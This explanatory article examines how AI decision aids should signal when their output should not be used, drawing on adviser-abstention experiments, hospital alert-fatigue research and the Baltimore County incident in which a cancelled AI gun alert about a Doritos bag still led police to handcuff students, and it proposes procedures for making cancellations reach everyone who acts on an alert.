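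The researchers randomly assigned 213 people to an adviser that always gave advice and 242 to one that sometimes didn't. They told the second group that their adviser would give advice when it was likely to help. On two randomly chosen decisions from the third to the sixth, this adviser showed the message "No advice available." Both groups then got advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often people switched to the recommended option on those two.

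| | Adviser that always advised | Adviser that sometimes abstained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rated themselves expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% | +15.1 points |
| Everyone else (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% | −5.3 points |

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether abstention affected the two groups differently. The difference was significant both with controls for factors such as initial confidence (p = 0.016) and without them (p = 0.027). With the controls, the effect of abstention was about 19 percentage points more favourable among the self-rated experts. The fall among everyone else was not significant by itself.

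Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often experts accepted advice. On questions they had first answered wrongly, experts with the constant adviser accepted 56.7% of its advice early on and 41.4% later. With the abstaining adviser, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. The researchers suggest that repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion is tiring and that the abstentions gave experts a rest. Experts with the abstaining adviser reported less mental effort, but in the researchers' analysis this accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of acceptance, so most of the effect needs another explanation.

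The abstentions were random, so the results don't depend on any particular rule for withholding advice. Better advice can't explain the results either, because the advice was sound for both groups. The experiment therefore isolates how people react to an adviser that sometimes gives no advice.

These same features mean the silences were not real applicability signals, since the adviser had good advice to give each time. Accepting the advice was also never a mistake. If an adviser is sometimes wrong, experts who accept more of its advice may also accept more of its errors. And because the message gave no reason for an individual silence, the experiment can't show whether a reason, such as "No advice, because you have not entered your debts", would have reassured the less confident group.

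The constant adviser's users also met more disagreement, because it recommended the other good option on the two decisions where one group got no advice. The researchers found no sign that this caused the experts' decline. They also excluded people who failed checks, including one on whether they had understood the instructions, whereas a hospital has to design for staff who skipped the training.

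### Giving a reason

Explaining why the guidance does not apply lets the user check the problem and perhaps fix it. But an explanation takes longer to read, and the software may not be able to identify the true cause. For example, a detector that compares 40 encoded numbers can establish that a patient is unusual without showing which symptom makes her unusual.

An early experiment supports telling people which feature is unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Two of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced them far too high. About half the participants saw a red message that warned of "an unusual combination" of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. They departed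 further from the model's price for both apartments than the other participants did.

Without the message, people who could see the model's formula corrected its mistakes less than people who saw only its predicted price, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them. With the message, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups.

Shashikumar and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that flagging unusual cases helps users correct an AI's mistakes. The experiment supports that claim for a message that appears beside a visible output and names a feature anyone can check. It gives weaker support for COMPOSER's "indeterminate", which replaces the score and gives no reason. Participants saw the message only for apartments that the model had priced badly, so the experiment could not measure the harm from needless signals. A fair test would include some unusual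 apartments that the model priced correctly.

In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) at the University of Washington tested giving users a number instead of a reason. They converted an unfamiliarity score into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 for health apps that assess skin photographs, lung sounds and the movements of people with possible Parkinson's disease. They scaled it so that 95% of familiar inputs scored at least 90. In an online study, 192 people saw simulated results with and without the score. Participants trusted results more when the score was high and less when it was low. They were also more willing to base a medical decision on a high-scoring result, though the effect on decisions was smaller than the effect on trust.

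The participants judged other people's data, and their decisions had no consequences. Some inputs were obviously wrong, such as a face given to the skin app, so participants may have reacted to the picture as well as the score. Park and colleagues suggest assigning scores at random to separate the two effects.

A more serious problem is that a high score can be misleading. The skin model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74% on a second collection of photographs of skin tumours. One of the detectors used to calculate the score placed only about 10% of those photographs outside the familiar range, so the other 90% would have scored 90 or more. A user could easily mistake a score of 90 for a 90% chance that the diagnosis was right. A message that appears only when the detector finds a problem would miss the same photographs, but it would not show the user a high score for them.

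### Before or after the person has formed a view

An early signal can prompt someone to look harder from the start, and it saves them from reading an output they shouldn't use. A later signal lets them form an opinion without the software's influence. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend that professionals make their own estimate before they see a model's. In another of their experiments, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw its formula corrected its mistakes as well as people who didn't see it. This may be because estimating first forced them to notice the extra bathrooms.

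Asking for the doctor's opinion first takes time, so it suits a difficult diagnosis better than a routine check. If the input is bad, the signal should come immediately, while the patient is still in the room and the nurse can take another photograph. If the patient is unfamiliar to the software, it could ask for the doctor's opinion first and then explain why it is giving no guidance. None of these experiments varied the timing of the signal itself, so these recommendations rest on indirect evidence.

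### Interruptions and alert fatigue

A window that a nurse has to close breaks her concentration, but she is less likely to miss it than a note in the record. Interrupting is best when the signal cancels an alert that someone may already be acting on. For example, if a school's staff overlook the cancellation of a gun alert, armed officers may confront a child.

If software interrupts people too often, they start to dismiss its messages without thinking, which is called alert fatigue. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. It also describes a hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, leaving about four significant alerts per admission. The hospital withdrew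 the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts.

Needless warnings do harm by teaching a habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that overriding can become automatic, so that clinicians also overlook the warnings that could prevent harm. Suppose an unfamiliarity check gives 150 signals a month, and the AI's output is actually wrong in 15 of those cases. A doctor who investigates carefully finds no error nine times out of ten. The chance of finding none in ten investigations in a row is

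0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%.

If staff come to dismiss 87% of the signals without distinguishing between them, they will investigate only about two of the 15 errors. The check will then lose most of its benefit, even though it still detects the same cases.

The number of messages per person seems to matter too. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them and reported being less vigilant than nurses who received fewer than 10. Busier wards may both produce more alerts and tire nurses more, so this doesn't prove that the alerts were the cause. By contrast, the San Diego nurses, who each received fewer than two sepsis alerts a month, answered nearly all of them.

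An override doesn't always mean the clinician ignored the warning. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that the message may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to disagree. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that doctors overrode an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients 742 times out of 1,243 (59.6%). In 650 of those overrides, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient, all of which are reasonable responses. A hospital that counted only overrides would have classed these as failures. Hospitals should also find out what staff did next and whether the patient came to harm.

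Timing and usefulness affect whether people read a message. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that used the patient's general list of diagnoses instead of the reason for admission, and offered the nurse no action to take.

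*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* proposes warning doctors whenever a patient's values fall outside the range of the training data, as a "cognitive speedbump" that prompts them to verify the output. This is reasonable if such warnings are rare. A hospital could interrupt doctors only when a wrong output would cause serious harm, and display the other signals beside the result. Hospitals have tried tiering drug alerts in a similar way, but the evidence comes from single sites.

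Withholding the output makes alert fatigue less dangerous, because a doctor who closes the message still can't see the doubtful result. But if the tool withholds output too often, staff may stop opening it.

### One message written badly and well

For the photograph of the rash, a developer might write:

> Warning: out-of-distribution input (p = 0.004). Malignant: 95%. Interpret with caution. [OK]

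The nurse will probably remember "malignant, 95%", the one part she should disregard. She may not know what "out-of-distribution" means, and she could mistake the p-value for the chance of cancer. She can't tell from "Interpret with caution" what to do, and she can dismiss the whole message with one click.

A better version would be:

> Not assessed. This photograph may not show a mole, and this tool can assess only moles. The patient could still have a serious skin condition.
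>
> If this is a mole, take a closer photograph in good light. If it isn't, ask a doctor to examine the patient.
>
> [Take another photograph] [Refer to a doctor]

This version hides the percentage and gives a reason that the nurse can check by looking at the patient's arm. The third sentence is meant to keep her from reading the missing result as good news. The buttons let her act on the message immediately, and the software should save "not assessed" in the record so that the next doctor doesn't find a blank. Before using the message, the clinic could show it to several nurses who haven't seen it and ask each what she would do next.

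## Making a cancelled gun alert reach everyone who acts on it

On 20 October 2025, armed police handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Software had mistaken something in his hand for a gun. School safety staff noticed the mistake and cancelled the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. The cancellation, an applicability signal given by people instead of software, meant that nobody should act on the AI's output. The principal overlooked it, and the responding officers had not seen it.

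Most proposals for preventing a repeat would change how the company, the school district and the police tell each other that an alert has been cancelled. Unlike a stricter threshold, these changes reduce the harm from false alerts without making the software miss more guns.

### From the camera to the police

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells Gun Detect, software that searches images from existing security cameras for visible firearms. The company says more than 600 schools have used it (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). Baltimore County introduced it in 2023 and had it in all 165 of its schools by the following spring. An alert there passes through four stages.

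| Stage | Decision | What it could signal |
|---|---|---|
| Camera software | Whether an object looks enough like a gun to flag | "Poor light" or "object too small to judge" |
| Omnilert's reviewers | Whether to forward the flag to the district | "Possible gun, image unclear" |
| District safety staff | Whether to validate the alert and notify police, or cancel it | A cancellation to everyone who got the alert |
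| Police | Whether and how to respond | A question to the safety staff: "Is this alert still active?" |

The cancellation is an existing feature of the system, while the other signals are suggestions. Principals and some other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). A principal may therefore receive a picture that appears to show a pupil with a gun, but should leave the response to the safety staff.

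### The evening of 20 October

Omnilert alerted the district at 7:04 p.m. Allen and three teammates were waiting for a lift home after football practice, and the sun had set. The company's spokesman told Griffin (2025) that its reviewers saw an image that closely resembled someone holding a gun and forwarded it "within seconds", with a short video and the camera's location. He blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it, and said most people would still think it looked like a gun. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it "looked like a bag of chips".

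By 7:06, three people had reviewed the alert and cancelled it: the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a member of the police department who works with the schools. They correctly saw that there was no gun, so the system's human check had worked. The software sent a second text message announcing the cancellation.

At 7:17, the principal, Kate Smith, reported the original alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. The school day was over, so the officer called the local precinct.

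The first officer arrived at 7:23. The district describes the call as "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". It doesn't mention that the report came from software or that three people had already rejected it. An officer who hears that description will expect to meet someone armed. Robert Dillon's lawyers believe the investigator in the Florida face-search case likewise received a "93% match" without the warnings that should have come with it.

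Allen told Griffin that he had put the empty bag in his pocket a few minutes before the police pulled up. The officers pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him, searched him and found the bag.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints about the system, and sent its findings to the district in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, investigators concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than the bag itself. He was holding an item at a slight angle near his hip or pocket, and it extended slightly beyond his fingers. Matthews adds that the object's reflective properties contributed. This is compatible with the company's explanation and suggests that many other objects, including a phone or a set of keys, could trigger the same mistake.

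Five people from the school system and ten from the police department received the alert. Omnilert says that all of them were also told it had been cancelled. If so, ten members of the police department were told about 11 minutes before the resource officer heard from the principal, and a colleague of theirs had helped to cancel the alert. The officers the department sent to the school did not know about the cancellation.

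The investigators also explained how the principal could have missed the second text. She opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. They wrote that using a phone to zoom in on the student's hand "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text ...". She told them that she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and spoken to police before she noticed the cancellation. By then, the police had cleared the school grounds.

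This is a fault in the design as well as a lapse by one person. Recipients had to judge a small object in a picture, so they would naturally enlarge the picture, which could hide the notice that the alert had been cancelled.

The district told investigators that it had trained administrators and principals in person before activating the system. The inspector general couldn't verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs. There had been only a few meetings about the alerts and no individual training. A principal could therefore have received her first alert without having practised what to do if it was cancelled.

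The inspector general made three main recommendations:

- The district should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the alert in the same format.
- Executive staff and the police should train on the alert procedures twice a year.

Using the app, as recommended, will help only if the cancellation stays visible while someone enlarges the picture. The report also warned that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. None of the three recommendations fully solves that problem, because a precinct that learns of an alert by telephone has no app to check.

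The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It retrained all administrators in November 2025, and the police department took part in retraining too. It also promised reminders in its annual safety exercises, although the inspector general had asked for training twice a year.

Allen is Black, and his family suspected that the software was biased. The inspector general found no bias and noted that the software considers moving objects, not race or gender. Software can ignore race and still make more mistakes about some groups, so comparing false alert rates across groups would be stronger evidence. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have contacted police if the students had been white, a question that testing the software can't answer.

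### The district's and the company's defence

The district and the company both defended the original alert. The district argued that its safety staff had cancelled it quickly and that the principal should have contacted the central office before anyone called the police. That rule is reasonable, but staff may not have known it well. Two days after the incident, Griffin reported that the principal had followed protocol by telling the resource officer. In a statement six days later, the district said it would take steps to ensure staff understood "established protocols".

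The principal's choice is also easier to defend than it first seems, because she believed that a student on her campus might have a gun. If she had been right and had waited, people could have died. A good procedure has to work even when a worried person acts on old information. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that when something really bad happens, "you have multiple failure points". He later commended both agencies for reviewing the incident with him and said they had shown him cases where the system had helped prevent harm.

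In November 2026, Omnilert apologised to the students but defended sending anything that could be a firearm to trained people, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) carries the statement, in which the company also said the quick cancellation showed why human review matters. The argument for sending doubtful objects to reviewers is sound as long as a mistaken flag takes only a minute of their time. At Kenwood, the alert also went to people outside the review, and the consequences were much more serious. Omnilert's point that it notified everyone is weaker, because a message doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed it.

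The police said officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". Even if that is right, it does not explain why the information was out of date.

### The students' lawsuit

Allen and his three teammates sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials. No court has ruled on their claims, so the following points are allegations.

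The complaint alleges that the software gave a 90% probability of a gun and that Omnilert's reviewers missed the mistake. More than ten minutes after the cancellation, the principal allegedly took a screenshot of the footage and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to police. A screenshot would explain how the alert became separated from its cancellation, because it does not change when someone updates the original.

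At least six police cars then arrived, according to the complaint. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes eight officers running towards the students, several with guns drawn. The officers allegedly handcuffed and searched all four students, though early reports described only Allen's arrest. An officer then commented, "It's the Omnilert." This gave the officers a reason to ask whether the alert was still active, but only if they knew it before they drew their guns.

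*Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". This seems too broad, because three people reviewed the alert and cancelled it under a written procedure. The timeline better supports the students' lawyers' narrower claim, in *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, 2026), that the protocols were not sufficient to stop cancelled alerts.

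The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Gun Detect or similar systems until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), the students say in their complaint that Kenwood still uses the system.

### From 10,000 flags to fewer than four police calls

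The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. Applied to 10,000 initial flags, these figures give

forwarded to the district = 10,000 × 0.04 = 400

requiring police = fewer than 400 × 0.01 = 4.

The lawsuit calls this a false positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews points out that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the figure isn't a simple error rate. If a student brings a realistic toy gun to school, the software is right to flag it and the safety staff may be right not to call the police. The 1% therefore measures how often police were needed, and the share of alerts involving something gun-like must be higher.

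The figures also leave out guns the software missed, since those produce no flag. They don't measure how often the software misjudges an image, either. If 7,000 cameras each supplied one image a second for eight hours, the software would examine about 200 million images a day. Even a tiny error rate per image would produce many false flags.

The figures are more useful for deciding who should see an alert. The reviewers forwarded only one in 25 of the original flags to the district, and the county allocated $560,000 a year for this screening. But a forwarded alert still had less than a 1% chance of requiring police, so sending officers before the safety staff had checked it would nearly always have been a mistake. The software's 90% figure for the Kenwood image is no reason to skip that check, because it can't have meant a 90% chance of a real gun unless most forwarded alerts had far lower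 scores.

Individual schools get little practice. The Baltimore Banner reports "thousands" of alerts since 2023. If there were 4,000 over two years, each of the 165 schools would have averaged about 12 a year and needed the police about once every eight years at most. Few principals would ever see a real emergency begin with an alert, and many would rarely have to deal with a cancellation out of hours.

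### The missed gun at Antioch High School

In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, aged 16, at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and then killed himself. The school used Omnilert. In May 2026, a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the firm that installed and maintained the system. According to Matthews, the suit alleges that the software was running but did not identify the handgun before the shooting began. It also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose limits related to camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility. No court has established these claims.

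Distance matters because a far-off gun covers few pixels. Suppose a camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide and has a lens that covers a width equal to twice the distance. A handgun 20 cm long, seen from the side, then covers

1,920 × 0.2 / (2 × distance in metres) = 192 / distance pixels.

A handgun covers about 38 pixels at 5 metres and 10 pixels at 20 metres. If the software needed 30 pixels to recognise one (an invented figure), it would be unreliable beyond about 6 metres. Poor light or a hand around the grip would shorten that range, and an ordinary camera can't detect a gun inside a bag.

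A vendor could disclose these limits with a map of each school showing where the software can recognise a handgun by day and after dark. The software could also report when a camera is too dark, dirty or badly aimed to use. Without such signals, staff may take the absence of an alert to mean that nobody is armed, much as some clinicians may have taken "the model defers to you" to mean that a disease was absent. A map could have shown the school where it needed another camera or a guard, though it would not have stopped the gunman by itself.

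The Kenwood lawsuit supports a stricter threshold, and the Antioch lawsuit supports a looser one. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where an AI system identified six real firearms. That is a serious benefit, but the system's value also depends on how many guns it missed and how many false alerts it raised.

### A sensor that stayed in testing

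Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania discovered its weapons detector's errors before relying on it. The school tested CurvePoint's Wi-AI, which looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals. The system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The district did not put it into service and will get its money back.

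The school had hoped for 95% accuracy, but the superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said the system was "not near" that. Even 95% could have been far too low. If 1,500 unarmed students enter a school each morning and the system is wrong about 5% of them, it produces 75 false alerts a day. A school should set separate targets for false alerts and missed weapons before a trial starts.

CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". That amounts to a signal that the detector's guidance does not apply anywhere in the building. Detectors that learn from radio signals may need testing at each site, since walls and metal furniture also affect radio signals. CurvePoint says it isn't currently supporting operational use anywhere.

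The trial led the school to reject one tool, but the school still uses OpenGate, a walk-through detector. WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026) reports that the district decided in September 2026 to add OpenGate at all five of its elementary schools for $121,000.

### A procedure for cancellations

The simplest improvement is to attach the cancellation to the alert. When safety staff cancel an alert, the software should print "Cancelled at 7:06 p.m., no gun found" across the picture and the video, so the words stay visible when someone zooms in. The resource officer and the precinct would then see the warning in any screenshot taken after the cancellation. Earlier screenshots would lack it, so every alert also needs a number that anyone can use to look up its current status.

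The police also need to know when an alert has been cancelled. Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, a web page about the case, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the dispatch system, having dispatchers check an alert before they send officers, and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. Checking first would delay officers if the gun is real. A dispatcher could avoid that delay by sending officers immediately, checking the alert while they drive, and telling them by radio if safety staff have cancelled it. The first officer reached Kenwood about six minutes after the principal's report, which would have left time for this check.

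Limiting who can escalate an alert reduces the number of places where the procedure can fail. Suppose each person who is able to start a police response has a 2% chance of overlooking a cancellation. With 15 such people, the chance that at least one overlooks it is

1 − 0.98¹⁵ ≈ 26%,

compared with about 6% for three people. (This assumes that they make mistakes independently.) Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs the team, told Griffin that "principals are not security experts" and that his district had had no false positives. He was probably not counting toy weapons, since he also described contacting the parents of students who had played with them. Baltimore County is much larger, so its central team has more alerts to handle and is less likely to know a particular school.

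The drawback is that principals know their students and buildings. After reviewing an alert, Stoddard's team uses that knowledge by sending principals a picture and asking who the student is. A small team can also make a mistake or be unavailable, so the procedure needs a second person on call. The Lawyers' Committee would require designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule should apply only to people relying on the software's picture. A teacher who sees a gun in a student's hand should call the police immediately, whatever the alert's status.

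The software should also require anyone who has opened an alert to confirm that they have seen its cancellation. If someone hasn't confirmed within a minute, a member of the safety staff should phone them. At Kenwood, staff had 11 minutes to make that call. To avoid needless interruptions, the district could require confirmation only from the dispatch centre and people who can contact police. Someone can tap to confirm without understanding the message, so the cancelled status should stay on the picture afterwards.

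Rehearsals would test the rest of the procedure. A useful exercise would take place in the evening, with the resource officer off site and the cancellation arriving while the principal has the video open. She would then phone the precinct to report the old alert, and the district would record whether the dispatcher found the cancellation and how long the cancellation took to reach the officers. The police should use actual dispatchers but not send armed officers to the school. The district should also record who attended, since a principal who missed the exercise may receive the next alert.
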